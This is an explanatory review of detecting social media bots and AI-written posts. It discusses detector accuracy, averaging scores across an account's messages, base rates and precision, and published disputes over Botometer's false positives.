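An AUC of 0.990 means that the detector ranks 1% of human-AI pairs in the wrong order. For the shortest messages, the share is 8%. Giving the generating model a user's earlier conversations raised the share of wrongly ranked pairs from 1.4% to 4.7%. The larger model's messages were also harder to detect, especially for Binoculars, which lost about half of its advantage over guessing. Both generating models date from 2025, and bot operators can now use stronger ones, so Trokhymovych and colleagues recommend retraining detectors regularly. The AUC was above 0.93 for every language except Chinese, where it was 0.733.

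Detectors can classify some short texts accurately. In *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text* (2026), RoBERTa detectors had an AUC of 0.874 on 25 characters of scientific writing and 0.999 on 200. But each was trained on text of a single length and kind, and tweets vary much more in subject and style.

Most studies of AI-written posts leave out short ones. *Machines in the Crowd?* (La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli, 2025) used Fast-DetectGPT only on Reddit comments of at least 250 tokens, which excluded about three quarters of 38 million comments. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) set the minimum at 200 characters and still found that Fast-DetectGPT could not reliably detect comments by most modern models. The average human message collected by Trokhymovych and colleagues is 156 characters long, too short for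 either study.

The alternative is to pool an author's posts. *PILOT* (2025), a tool for customising social media feeds, joins up to about 900 characters of an author's recent posts before running Binoculars, because most single posts are too short for it. But in *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, most of the joined texts of known bots scored near zero on OpenAI's detector, which meant "human". The detector was designed for one continuous text, and the tweets had not been written in one session. Scoring each tweet separately and averaging the scores avoids this problem.

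### Why messages add up

On Fox8-23, averaging raised mBERT's AUC from 0.720 for one message to 0.989 for a whole account. To find out how many messages are needed, Trokhymovych and colleagues drew a fixed number at random from each account and repeated the test 100 times. With 20 messages per account, the AUC was about 0.97.

To illustrate the effect, suppose human messages score 0 on average, AI-written messages score 0.82 on average, and both sets of scores follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of 1. A random AI-written message then scores higher than a random human one 72% of the time, which matches mBERT's result for one message.

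Now average four messages from each account. High and low scores partly cancel, so the averages are only half as spread out as single scores, but the gap between the two groups is still 0.82. Measured in standard deviations, the separation has doubled. It grows with the square root of the number of independent messages, *n*:

AUC = Φ(0.82 × √*n* ÷ √2)

Here Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard normal curve that lies below *x*.

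| Independent messages | AUC in the illustration |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.72 |
| 2 | 0.79 |
| 5 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 0.97 |
| 20 | 0.995 |

The gain matters most when false alarms must be rare. In this model, if the cut-off wrongly flags 5% of humans, a detector with an AUC of 0.72 catches only about 21% of AI-written messages, while one with an AUC of 0.97 catches about 84% of AI-powered accounts.

The observed 0.97 for 20 messages is what the model predicts for about ten independent ones, probably because messages from one account resemble each other. Some people always write in tidy, predictable sentences, and averaging more of their messages will not change that. An average correlation of only 0.05 between the scores of an account's messages would make 20 messages about as informative as ten independent ones. Real scores may also not follow normal curves, so the figure of ten is only an illustration.

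The same reasoning explains why each further message adds less. Fox8-23 contains about 131 tweets per bot, but the AUC of 0.989 for whole accounts is what we would expect from only about 15 independent messages.

It also helps explain why, in the first table, the three adapted language models have similar AUCs for single messages from Fox8-23 (0.714 to 0.722) but differ more on whole accounts (0.941 to 0.989). Gemma 3's errors probably recur more often within an account, so averaging cancels less of the error. On the new dataset, averaging raised OSM-Det's AUC only from 0.603 to 0.626. OSM-Det was trained only on English data, so its scores may shift with the language, and that shift would affect everything a user writes.

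### The theory of sample size

*On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) gives the general mathematical result, with Twitter accounts as the main example. It starts from the total variation distance between human and AI-written text, δ, which is the largest gap between recall and false positive rate that any detector could achieve on one text. If δ is 0.1, a detector that wrongly flags 5% of human texts can catch at most 15% of AI-written ones, and its AUC cannot exceed about 0.6.

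Earlier researchers had argued that detection becomes impossible as δ shrinks. Chakraborty and colleagues reply that δ describes a single text and that a detector can often use several. For independent texts, the number needed to reach a given AUC grows in proportion to

(1 ÷ δ²) × log(1 ÷ (1 − AUC))

Halving δ quadruples the number of texts needed, while raising the target AUC from 0.9 to 0.99 only doubles it. A second theorem covers texts that depend on each other, as an account's tweets do, and shows that more of them are needed. Both theorems describe how the number grows but don't give the number itself, so a researcher cannot use them to determine whether 20 tweets are enough.

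The paper also reports that using two texts instead of one raised a detector's AUC from 73% to 97%. Under the normal model above, the second text should have raised it only to about 81%. But the researchers trained a new classifier on pairs of texts instead of averaging two scores, so the extra gain may come from the training.

Schnell (2026) cautions in *Who Wrote This?* that more text can never make the best possible detector worse, but drives its error towards zero only under further assumptions about how human and AI-written texts differ. The theorems of Chakraborty and colleagues assume that every text in a sample comes from the same kind of author, which is not true of an account that mixes its owner's writing with a language model's.

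### A smaller gain on TwiBot-20

A small comparison that students ran on TwiBot-20 suggests that combining tweets does not always help that much. The students used almost the same neural network throughout and gave it more data at each step.

| Information used | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Text of one tweet | 65.5% |
| Text and metadata of one tweet | 65.6% |
| Several tweets, with summary statistics | 70.2% |
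| Several tweets and account data | 73.3% |

A classifier that always answered "bot" would be right about 56% of the time on this dataset. With roughly equal classes, 65.5% accuracy corresponds to a separation of about 0.8 standard deviations between the classes, almost the same as mBERT's for one tweet on Fox8-23. By the same rough calculation, the extra tweets added less information than one more independent message would have.

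The difference probably lies in what the classifiers detect. TwiBot-20 labels accounts as bots for many reasons, whether or not a language model wrote their tweets. A network trained on it may rely on an account's usual subjects, and a second tweet on the same subject adds little. The students' best result, 76.2%, came from a different kind of classifier, a random forest.

### What Fox8-23 can test

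Averaging worked much better on Fox8-23, but the bots in that dataset were unusually easy to find because their operator had not filtered out ChatGPT's standard refusals. *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet* searched for tweets containing "as an ai language model", a phrase from those refusals, and found 9,112 accounts. The 1,140 accounts that linked to at least one of three suspicious websites became the dataset's bots.

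The refusals can't explain the high AUC, because the 1,205 tweets that contain them make up less than 1% of the bots' tweets, too few to move most accounts' averages much. The larger problem is that all 1,140 bots belong to one network that used ChatGPT in early 2023. Trokhymovych and colleagues report a margin of error of only 0.002 for the AUC of 0.989, but this covers only chance variation among accounts from this network, not the possibility that another operator's bots write differently. Trokhymovych and colleagues warn that detectors that do well on Fox8-23 may perform poorly against today's more advanced bots.

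The benchmark's human accounts come from four older datasets, and their tweets date from years before ChatGPT. This guarantees that people wrote the tweets, but it also means the benchmark includes no people who use a language model to write or edit their posts.

*Anatomy* had earlier scored each tweet with OpenAI's detector and averaged the scores for each account. The best cut-off gave an F1 score of 0.84 on Fox8-23. When applied to 1,986 randomly chosen Twitter accounts from May 2023, the same cut-off labelled 815 (41%) as bots. On manual inspection, only a few of the 250 highest-scoring accounts looked suspicious.

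Many of the accounts falsely flagged as bots had only one or two usable tweets, and these were very short. "Thank you" and "amen" each scored above 60, when the cut-off was 52.7. Among accounts with at least four usable tweets, the average score no longer differed significantly from that of the humans in Fox8-23. OpenAI has since withdrawn its detector. mBERT is far better at this task, but no comparable trial of it on random accounts has appeared. Any such trial should set a minimum number of messages per account.

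### Account-level detectors for AI-driven bots

*TRACE-Bot* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) combines an account's profile with its posting pattern and signs of AI-written text. It compresses the account's sequence of original tweets, retweets and replies to measure how repetitive the sequence is. For the text, it summarizes the scores that Fast-DetectGPT and a second detector of AI-written text give the account's tweets.

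The researchers tested the program on Fox8-23 and on BotSim-24, a dataset from a simulated social network. They removed one or two kinds of information at a time to see what each contributed.

| Information used | Accuracy on Fox8-23 | Accuracy on BotSim-24 |
|---|---|---|
| All three kinds | 98.5% | 97.5% |
| Profile only | 98.5% | 99.0% |
| Order of tweets, retweets and replies only | 88.2% | 55.0% |
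| Scores for AI-written text only | 82.2% | 79.5% |

The profile alone did as well as the full program on Fox8-23 and better on BotSim-24. These results don't show that AI-driven bots can be detected from their profiles, because Wang and colleagues split the accounts at random. This put bots from the same network in both the training and test data, which *LOBO* showed can make detection much easier. Many of these bots mention cryptocurrencies in their descriptions. The human accounts also come from older collections, so differences between the profiles may reflect when researchers collected the accounts.

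Botometer's developers trained it before ChatGPT existed, and it caught almost none of the Fox8-23 bots. The profile signals that work within this dataset evidently differ from those that identified older bots. This makes mBERT's AUC of 0.989 more impressive than the 98.5% accuracy, since mBERT had no Fox8-23 examples to learn from.

Katyal (2026), in *Account-history features for social bot detection*, argues that detectors should rely mainly on profiles because a bot operator can easily rewrite text but cannot change an account's age. On 2,432 older Twitter accounts, 24 profile features gave an AUC of 0.977, while features of the account's description and one tweet gave 0.830. Katyal then simulated a language model's rewriting of the bots' tweets, for example by removing surplus links and hashtags. The text AUC fell from 0.842 to 0.785, while the profile AUC stayed essentially the same.

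The test guaranteed that stability, because the rewriting changed only the text. The comparison also favored profile-based detection. Twitter had verified 46% of the humans but only about 1% of the bots, so many of the humans were probably celebrities or other prominent people. Account age differed more between the two groups than any other feature, with bot accounts nearly 1,000 days newer on average. However, most of the Fox8-23 bots used accounts more than seven years old.

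Harder tests would help show how much each kind of information contributes to detection. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026) proposes comparing bots with genuine users who post just as often, and testing detectors on later events and different platforms from those they were trained on.

### AI-written text on accounts run by people

Even a perfect detector of AI-written text would not reliably identify bots, because people also post AI-written text. *Anatomy* checked 100 of the accounts that had posted "as an ai language model" and judged 76 to be people sharing or retweeting ChatGPT's answers.

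Language models have since become common among ordinary users. Wu, Ng and colleagues (2026), in *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity*, scored 995,629 LinkedIn posts of at least 50 words for signs of AI writing or editing. They cite an estimate that language models generate more than 40% of long posts on the site. Among 44,936 authors they followed over time, AI scores rose noticeably for 6,616 and fell by a similar amount for 6,314. The study provides no evidence that these authors were bots.

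Combining messages cannot solve this problem and can make it worse. Suppose a woman has a language model polish everything she posts. A detector's score for one message might be inconclusive. Its score for twenty would show with near certainty that AI wrote them, and anyone who treated it as a bot score would wrongly be nearly certain that she is a bot. If she polishes only half of her posts, her average in the normal model would lie midway between the two groups. With the cut-off at that midpoint, her account would be equally likely to be classified either way.

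Detectors of AI-written text also shouldn't flag a weather bot that fills in a template or a bot that only retweets people, however many messages they examine, because neither bot posts AI-written text.

Schnell separates three claims that people tend to merge: that a text resembles AI writing, that a language model produced it, and that a particular person did a particular thing. Each claim goes further than the one before and needs its own evidence. For the Fox8-23 bots, that evidence came from outside the wording of the posts. The accounts linked to the same three websites and followed, on average, about 13 others in the network.

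## How likely a flagged account is to be a bot

The chance that a flagged account is a bot depends on the classifier's error rates and on the base rate, which is the share of all checked accounts that are bots. If bots are rare enough, most flags will be wrong even when the classifier is good.

### The odds before and after a flag

Suppose a classifier judges *N* tweets, and a share *b* of them come from bots. It flags a share *r* of the bot tweets (its recall) and a share *f* of the human tweets (its false positive rate). The flagged tweets then include *N* × *b* × *r* from bots and *N* × (1 − *b*) × *f* from humans. Dividing the bot tweets by the human ones gives the odds that a flagged tweet came from a bot:

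odds after the flag = (*b* ÷ (1 − *b*)) × (*r* ÷ *f*)

Here *b* ÷ (1 − *b*) is the odds before the flag, and *r* ÷ *f* is the likelihood ratio. Odds of 3 mean three bot tweets for every human one, which is a probability of 3 ÷ 4, or 75%.

A classifier with 96% recall and a 4% false positive rate has a likelihood ratio of 24. The 2018 tweet-level network may have performed about this well.

| Base rate | Odds before the flag | Odds after the flag | Precision |
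|---|---|---|---|
| 29%, as in the 2018 data | 0.41 | 9.8 | 91% |
| 5% | 0.053 | 1.26 | 56% |
| 1% | 0.010 | 0.24 | 20% |

If bots write 5% of tweets, 10,000 tweets include 500 from bots and 9,500 from humans. The classifier flags 480 of the bot tweets and 380 of the human ones, so about 44% of its flags are wrong.

The 4% false positive rate is an assumption, because Kudugunta and Ferrara give only averaged precision and recall. If their test data had the same mix of bot and human tweets as the whole dataset, an accuracy of 96.3% would be consistent with any false positive rate from zero to about 5%. A network that flagged 90% of bot tweets and 1% of human ones would have almost the same accuracy, but its likelihood ratio would be 90, and its precision at a 5% base rate would be 83% instead of 56%.

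### A likelihood ratio that rests on two mistakes

The decision tree for Nordic tweets flagged 92% of the automated English tweets and only 2 of the 3,869 human ones. Its likelihood ratio was therefore about 1,800, which gives a precision of about 95% even at a base rate of 1%. (A flag from this tree concerns the tweet's wording, not the account.)

But two errors are too few to estimate the rate precisely. Repeating the test on another 3,869 human tweets of the same kind could easily produce no errors, or five. A 95% confidence interval for the false positive rate runs from about 0.006% to 0.19%. The likelihood ratio could therefore be anywhere from about 490 to 15,000, and the precision at a 1% base rate from 83% to 99%.

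That interval covers only chance variation among similar tweets. The tree's results on Swedish and Finnish suggest that a change of data matters more. The precision and recall that Lundberg and colleagues report for those languages imply that the tree wrongly flagged about 80 of 9,131 human tweets and caught only 49% of the automated ones. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 56, far below the bottom of the interval for English. At a base rate of 1%, precision would be 36%.

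### Share of accounts and share of tweets

If 50 of 1,000 accounts are bots that each post 10 tweets a day and the other 950 are people who each post two, bots are 5% of the accounts but write 500 of the 2,400 daily tweets, or 21%.

The right base rate depends on how someone came across the tweet. If a researcher draws a tweet at random from the day's stream and the assumed classifier flags it, the chance that it came from a bot is 86%. If she instead draws an account at random and the classifier flags one of its tweets, the chance is 56%, even if the tweet is the same. The chances differ because drawing from the stream favours accounts that tweet often, which in this example are the bots.

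Bots post more per account than people in some datasets and less in others. In the 2018 data, they made up 59% of accounts but wrote only 29% of tweets. In a labelled sample in *Where Has the Foreign Signal Gone?* (2026), they made up 43% of accounts and wrote 52% of posts. Neither dataset shows how common bots are on the whole platform, because researchers assemble labelled collections to have plenty of bots to study.

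Neither share is a good estimate for an account that someone already finds suspicious. In *When Does the Public Become Suspicious of Bots?*, Elmas (2026) analysed more than a million checks that members of the public made with Botometer between 2020 and 2023. The accounts they checked had a median of 591 followers, compared with 154 for a comparison sample, and had posted more tweets. Users also left 5,710 opinions on accounts they had checked, judging 23% to be bots, 16% cyborgs and 62% human. These opinions are a poor measure of the base rate because people who called an account human often claimed to be the person behind it.

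### Estimates of how common bots are

Twitter reported that false or spam accounts made up less than 5% of its "monetizable" daily users, meaning those who could be shown advertisements. This figure doesn't cover all accounts, and "false or spam" is not the same as automated. Hays and colleagues point out that platforms keep their detection methods secret and may have an incentive to misrepresent the number of bots.

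Botometer's developers estimated in 2017 that 9–15% of active accounts were bots. Elon Musk mentioned a figure of 20% in May 2022, while he was trying to get out of buying Twitter. *Unmasking Social Bots* (Giroux, Ariyarathne and colleagues, 2024) reports that his lawyers later claimed 33% of "visible accounts" were false or spam. The lawyers had used Botometer, but Kai-Cheng Yang, one of its developers, called the figure misleading and said the lawyers had not consulted him.

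*What is a Social Media Bot?* (2025) is the largest recent comparison, covering more than 200 million users. A summary from Carnegie Mellon University gives an average bot share of about 20% across seven global events and describes this as consistent with Musk's estimate. This is weak support for his estimate, because people who discuss a major event are not a random sample of users, and such events may attract bots. The share also varies between conversations. The analysis firm Cyabra found that about 20% of the accounts interacting with Musk's posts about the 2024 US election were bots, according to GZERO Media's *Musk promised to rid X of bots, but they love his tweets*. On two further posts, bots produced 40% of the activity.

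Estimates that count a classifier's flags have another problem, because the count includes the false alarms:

flagged share = *b* × *r* + (1 − *b*) × *f*

On a platform where 1% of accounts were bots, a classifier with 96% recall and a 4% false positive rate would flag 4.9% of accounts, so using the flagged share as an estimate of the share of bots would overstate it almost fivefold. Solving the equation for *b* corrects this, but only if the error rates are right for the accounts in question. If a classifier flags 20% of accounts, the true share of bots is 17% with the error rates above, but 14% if recall is really 80% and the false positive rate 10%.

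There is less evidence on the share of tweets that bots post. Lundberg and colleagues cite older estimates that 5–10% of users were bots and that bots posted 20–25% of tweets. These figures imply that the average bot posted two to six times as much as the average person, but they come from different sources. Similarweb, a firm that measures web traffic, concluded in September 2022 that bots produced a "very significant" amount of content even if they were only about 5% of daily users (quoted by Lenz). The hand-labelled Nordic samples are more trustworthy, but their automated share ranges from 6% to 23% by language, and they measure automated wording rather than bot accounts.

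No good estimate exists of the share of X accounts that are bots today. SpaceX, which now owns X, warns in its filing for a stock market listing that its user totals may include "fake, spam or bot accounts". Techdirt's *SpaceX's IPO Filing Shows Elon's Twitter 'Business Genius' Was A Fantasy* (2026) criticizes the filing for not separating these accounts from humans. In August 2026 X reported finding a farm of 200,000 Chinese bot accounts, according to TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm*, but the number of bots caught is little help in estimating the share that remains. Botometer's developers argue in Magdalene that the percentage has become very difficult to estimate and that any estimate needs a clear definition of the accounts it counts.

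A base rate of 5–15% is a reasonable assumption for a randomly chosen active account before 2023. The assumed classifier's precision would then be between 56% and 81%. A careful user would try several base rates in that range rather than rely on one.

### One flag among many tweets

A tweet-level classifier can make a mistake each time an account posts. If the false positive rate is 4% and errors are independent, a person with 100 tweets has a 98% chance of being flagged at least once (1 − 0.96^100). With ten tweets, the chance is 34%.

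A bot with 100 tweets is virtually certain to have at least one flagged, compared with 98% for a human account, so the likelihood ratio is 100% ÷ 98%, or about 1.02. At a base rate of 5%, finding a flagged tweet raises the probability that the account is a bot from 5% to 5.1%. Someone who scrolls through an opponent's history until the classifier flags a tweet has learned almost nothing about whether the opponent is a bot, although the tweet will look like evidence in a screenshot by itself.

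Real errors are unlikely to be independent, because people have habits. A shopkeeper who posts special offers all day will trigger the same false alarm repeatedly, while someone who chats with friends may never trigger it. Suppose the classifier flags 31% of the tweets of one person in ten and 1% of everyone else's. The overall false positive rate is still 4%, but the chance that a random person has at least one flag in 100 tweets falls to 67%. In the most extreme case, the classifier would flag every tweet by 4% of people and none by the rest, and the chance would be only 4%.

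When errors are correlated, fewer people are therefore ever wrongly flagged, but repeated flags are weaker evidence that an account is a bot. If errors are independent, flags on two tweets have a likelihood ratio of 24 × 24 = 576, which gives an 85% probability that the account is a bot at a base rate of 1%. If errors cluster as in the shopkeeper example, the ratio is only about 95 and the probability 49%. Averaging more of the shopkeeper's tweets would not remove this error.

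The same caution applies to suspicions a user had before the check. If a user suspects an account because it posts a lot of links, and the classifier flags it for the same reason, the links should count only once as evidence.

### Cleaning a sample and naming a person

Some errors are acceptable when the goal is to clean a large sample, which is the purpose of the Nordic tree. Suppose a linguist runs the assumed classifier on a million tweets, 5% of them from bots, and deletes everything it flags. She removes 48,000 of the 50,000 bot tweets and loses 38,000 of the 950,000 human ones. The share of bot tweets in her sample falls from 5% to 0.2%. Losing 4% of the human tweets will do little harm unless they differ from the rest in a way that matters to her research. If most of them are shopkeepers' offers, for example, she can no longer study how shopkeepers write.

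If she instead published the 86,000 flagged tweets as the work of bots, she would be wrong about 38,000 of them. The classifier makes the same errors in both cases, but each error on the published list would publicly misidentify a particular person as a bot.

A low false positive rate still produces many false flags on a large platform. SpaceX's *IPO Factsheet* (2026) reports about 350 million posts a day on X. If people wrote 90% of them, a false positive rate of 4% would produce 12.6 million false flags a day. Even the Nordic tree's lower rate for English would produce about 160,000.

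Before naming an account as a bot, an accuser can calculate how strong the evidence must be by dividing the desired odds by the odds before the flag. If 5% of accounts are bots, being 99% sure means raising the odds from 1:19 to 99:1, which takes a likelihood ratio of 99 × 19 = 1,881. A classifier with a ratio of 24 falls far short, so the rest would have to come from independent evidence, such as the timing of the account's posts.

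### Scores that mean what they appear to mean

The likelihood ratio of 24 is an average over all flagged tweets. A tweet that barely passed the cut-off is weaker evidence than one with the highest score, and a calibrated score preserves that difference. A classifier is calibrated if its scores match the observed frequencies, so that 70% of the tweets with a score of 0.7 come from bots.

Botometer's third version calibrated its scores with Platt's scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve that converts raw scores into probabilities without changing their order. But a score calibrated on one mixture of bots and humans is wrong for another. If half of the training accounts are bots, a calibrated score of 0.9 means the odds are 9 to 1 that an account from that mixture is a bot. Where only 5% of accounts are bots, the same evidence gives odds of 9 to 19, or a probability of 32%.

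Yang and colleagues describe how Botometer converted an account's score into a probability that the account is a bot, which they called the Complete Automation Probability. They fitted smooth curves to the scores of known bots and known humans, estimated from the curves how much more common a given score was among bots, and combined that ratio with an assumed base rate of 15%. If a score is six times as common among bots as among humans, the probability is 51%. With a base rate of 9%, the lower end of their 2017 estimate, it would be 37%. The method also assumes that new accounts' scores are distributed like those of the training accounts, which is doubtful for a new kind of bot.

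Yang and colleagues advise researchers to compare the whole distribution of scores between groups of accounts, rather than call every account above an arbitrary cut-off a bot. If researchers must classify each account as a bot or not, they recommend repeating the analysis with several cut-offs.

### Declining to give a verdict

A classifier can also leave doubtful cases unlabeled. Giroux and colleagues built an account-level classifier that does this using a Bayesian neural network, which learns a range of plausible values for each weight instead of a single value. For each account, the program draws 10,000 sets of weights and makes a prediction with each set. The average prediction is the estimated probability that the account is a bot, and the spread measures the model's uncertainty. The network also estimates the uncertainty that comes from randomness in the data, and the program combines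 this with the model's uncertainty.

The method gives a verdict only if the probability is more than three standard deviations from 0.5. An account with a probability of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.05 gets a verdict, because 0.8 is 0.3 away from 0.5 and three standard deviations are 0.15. If the standard deviation were 0.12, the account would get no verdict, because three standard deviations would be 0.36.

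One program used features that describe an account's sequence of actions and the content of its posts. When it withheld verdicts on 15.5% of humans and 17.6% of bots, accuracy on the rest rose from 92.5% to 96.6%, and the likelihood ratio of a "bot" verdict rose from about 12 to 29. If 5% of accounts were bots, precision would rise from 38% to about 60%, so four in ten of the accounts it called bots would still be human. The program withholds a verdict when an account's score is too close to 0.5, which suits test data with equal numbers of bots and humans. Where bots are rare, calling an account a bot should require much more evidence than calling it human.

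A confident verdict also does not guarantee that the error rates will hold for other accounts. Giroux and colleagues also tested an ordinary neural network, which wrongly flagged 9% of the humans in the test data but 56% of 6,142 spare human accounts from the same collections. The Bayesian network wrongly flagged only 8% of the spare accounts, which they attribute to better generalisation. But if the spare accounts were selected at random, the ordinary network should have done about equally well on both groups, so the two groups may have differed in some way that the paper does not report.

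## Human accounts mistaken for bots

When bots are rare, even a good classifier flags many people as bots. Two research teams have studied how often Botometer does this, one by scoring accounts already known to be human or bot, and the other by checking accounts that Botometer had flagged. Botometer judges accounts, so the error rates they found do not apply directly to a classifier that judges a single tweet.

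### Three months of daily scores

Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020), in *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, followed 4,134 accounts. The humans included 516 German and 502 US national politicians. The bots included 928 accounts, most of which were openly automated, and 27 German-language bots. The other 2,161 accounts came from a set of humans and bots that Botometer's developers had labelled by hand and used for training. A program requested every account's Botometer score once a day from 3 March to 2 June 2019.

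The AUC for distinguishing politicians from a single set of 928 self-declared bots, a task that should have been easy, was 0.93 for US politicians but only 0.77 for German politicians.

Because the bots were the same, the gap must come from the politicians. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser treat it as a difference between languages, but the score they used excludes all language features. They also found that most of the politicians Botometer wrongly flagged were largely inactive on Twitter. Another possible reason for the gap is that Botometer was trained on some of the politicians' accounts. Gallwitz and Kreil found that it flagged 47% of the US Congress in April 2018 but only 0.4% in May 2019, and they suspect that its developers had added those accounts to the training data.

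Botometer's separate score for English accounts gives better evidence that language matters. It did better than the language-independent score on accounts that Botometer's developers had labelled (an AUC of 0.90 against 0.86) but worse on German politicians and German bots (0.68 against 0.76). The second comparison is imprecise because it included only 27 German bots.

To see what results a researcher would get in practice, Rauchfleisch and Kaiser resampled the accounts so that 15% were bots. They then applied cut-offs from two published studies, one for the ordinary score and one for the Complete Automation Probability. The precision and recall they report imply the false positive rates in the last column.

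| Accounts and cut-off | Precision | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All accounts, score above 0.76 | 59% | 20% | about 2.5% |
| German politicians and the 928 bots, score above 0.76 | 24% | 10% | about 5.6% |
| All accounts, probability above 0.25 | 55% | 29% | about 4% |
| German politicians and the 928 bots, probability above 0.25 | 30% | 18% | about 7% |

Among the German politicians and the bots, three out of four accounts flagged at a cut-off of 0.76 were human, even though that cut-off was high enough to miss most of the bots. The likelihood ratio for this group was about 1.8, so a flag less than doubled the odds that an account was a bot.

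The scores also changed from day to day. The next table shows the share of accounts that scored above the cut-off on at least one day and below it on another.

| Accounts | Score of 0.76 | Probability of 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 928 labelled bots | 27.2% | 37.5% |
| German bots | 22.2% | 33.3% |
| Developers' bots | 13.9% | 17.7% |
| German politicians | 7.4% | 10.7% |
| Developers' humans | 3.1% | 4.7% |
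| US politicians | 0.6% | 1.0% |

Botometer used an account's latest tweets, so its score could change whenever the account posted. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this and advise researchers to score accounts immediately after collecting the data. That keeps the score relevant to the tweets under study, but about one in 14 German politicians would still have been classified as a bot on some days and as a human on others.

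### Looking up the people behind the flags

Keller and Klinger (2019) used Botometer to estimate that 9.9% of the 838,026 Twitter followers of German political parties were social bots. They did not share their data, so Gallwitz and Kreil collected the followers again in May 2019 and applied the same cut-off of 0.76. Botometer now flagged 270,572 of 521,991 accounts, or 52%. Gallwitz and Kreil sorted the flagged accounts by score and took every 2,500th, which gave them 109 accounts from across the range of scores.

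Gallwitz and Kreil drew their other sample from Dunn and colleagues (2020), who had studied tweets about vaccines and shared a list of 197,971 accounts that scored above 0.5. Taking every 1,500th account gave them 132, but 11 no longer existed, which left 121.

They checked when each account posted and what software it used, and read its tweets and exchanges with other users. They also tried to identify the owners of the vaccine accounts through search engines, LinkedIn, photographs and the staff pages of hospitals and universities. The supposed bots included a paediatrician in California, a medical student in Rwanda and a former director at the World Health Organization, all tweeting under their own names.

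Gallwitz and Kreil cite two other teams that checked Botometer's flags by hand. He et al. (2021) studied tweets about masks, and Poddar et al. (2021) studied opinions on vaccines during the pandemic.

| Accounts | Flagged accounts checked | Automated |
|---|---|---|
| Followers of German parties | 109 | 0 |
| Vaccine tweets, 2017–2019 | 121 | 5 |
| Mask tweets | 29 | 0 |
| Vaccine opinions in the pandemic | 68 | 1 |

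The five automated accounts in the second row included a feed of Dutch research jobs, a bot that retweeted a hashtag about green energy, and the account of a hospital doctor who used a service to manage tweets. None of them spread criticism of vaccines.

More than a fifth of the 109 flagged party followers had tweeted only once. One was a woman who had asked Microsoft for help with her account in 2017 and never got an answer. Gallwitz and Kreil found that any new account with a single tweet scored close to the maximum. Many other flagged accounts had been inactive for months or years, and six had sent at least one tweet through a game app that rewards players for advertising it.

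Gallwitz and Kreil conclude that the best guess for the number of social bots following the German parties is zero. However, finding none in a sample of 109 does not rule out a small share. If 3% of the flagged accounts (about 8,000) were bots, a sample of that size would still have a 4% chance of containing none.

### Which of the developers' objections hold

Yang and colleagues accuse some critics of cherry-picking small groups with many false positives to dismiss all bot detection. Cresci and colleagues make the same charge against Gallwitz and Kreil by name, for testing Botometer on members of Congress and Nobel laureates. The charge is fair for those lists. A tool that flags 36% of the staff of the German news agency dpa has a serious problem with journalists, but that figure is weak evidence about how it treats ordinary users. The charge does not apply to the 109 and 121 accounts, which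 Gallwitz and Kreil selected by a fixed rule from all the accounts Botometer had flagged.

Cresci and colleagues also object that Gallwitz and Kreil inspected only 0.04% of the flagged party followers. But the precision of an estimate depends on the number of accounts inspected and hardly at all on the percentage, and 109 accounts are plenty to distinguish a tool that is mostly right from one that is mostly wrong.

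Gallwitz and Kreil left the 11 missing vaccine accounts out of their count, so another objection, that they assumed suspended accounts were human, is mistaken for this sample. Even if all 11 had been bots, only 16 of the 132 accounts (12%) would have been automated.

The objections to the party study are stronger. Gallwitz and Kreil used a different version of Botometer than Keller and Klinger did, and their list of followers was collected 20 months later. That list could not include any bots that Twitter had removed in the meantime. The check therefore shows that Botometer's flags were unreliable in 2019, but not whether the accounts flagged in 2017 were bots.

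Cresci and colleagues are also right that Gallwitz and Kreil published no rules for deciding what counted as a bot and counted accounts as human even when an app had posted some of the tweets. Their paper mentions eight such accounts among the party followers, including a local party branch that shared its Facebook and Instagram posts. Counting all eight as bots would still leave 101 false alarms out of 109.

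The investigators also did not approach the task neutrally. Three years earlier, they had argued in *The Social Bot Fairy Tale* that there was no evidence social bots existed. They knew that Botometer had flagged every account they inspected. A better check would have mixed in unflagged accounts and hidden the scores. But readers can still verify that a named paediatrician exists, whatever the investigators believed beforehand.

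They go too far when they write that they have yet to see one credible example of a malicious social bot that poses as a person. The political retweeters in cresci-2017, with their stolen photographs and invented biographies, come very close to being one. Cresci and colleagues add that platforms have removed accounts after researchers identified them as malicious bots. Botometer's poor precision in these samples is a reason to distrust its counts, but not to conclude that nobody has found any bots.

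### The dispute over cut-offs

Gallwitz and Kreil call counting bots with a cut-off circular, because the choice of cut-off can produce almost any number. Among the party followers, Botometer flagged 67% as bots at a cut-off of 0.5 and 52% at 0.76. The argument is sound when nobody knows the error rates, but researchers who have measured them on similar accounts can correct the count.

Yang and colleagues, who developed Botometer, show the danger of arbitrary cut-offs with three sets of 2,000 tweets, two about cryptocurrencies and one about Apple shares. Likely bots posted a larger share of the cryptocurrency tweets than of the Apple tweets when the cut-off was 0.5, but a smaller share when it was 0.7.

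One research team prefers to compare whole distributions of scores. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser advise against this, because their datasets produced differently shaped distributions even when each contained 15% bots. Their objection is serious when the groups differ in language or activity, since a higher average score may only mean that more people in that group have stopped tweeting. It is weaker when the groups are otherwise similar. Both teams recommend labelling a sample of the accounts under study by hand to check whether the scores are valid for them.

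Botometer's developers also responded to the criticism by adding a dataset from Rauchfleisch and Kaiser to the training data for the fourth version. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser consider this version better overall than the third, but the accounts in their dataset can no longer be used to test it independently.

They had also suggested that some of the German politicians did automate their accounts. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser checked all 27 politicians who scored above 0.76 and found one possible case, a woman whose Facebook posts appeared automatically on Twitter.

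### What carries over to single tweets

Some causes of Botometer's errors don't apply to classifiers that use only the text of one tweet. Botometer uses up to 200 tweets, so it does poorly on accounts with almost no history. A text-only classifier doesn't use that history, so it doesn't penalise people for posting rarely. It also normally gives the same tweet the same score every day, although it may score the author's next tweet quite differently. Scores that depend on likes or profile metadata are less stable because those numbers change.

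Like the fitness app's user, the game players are people whose accounts post automatic messages. A tweet-level classifier would be right to flag those messages, and the only mistake would be to then call the players bots.

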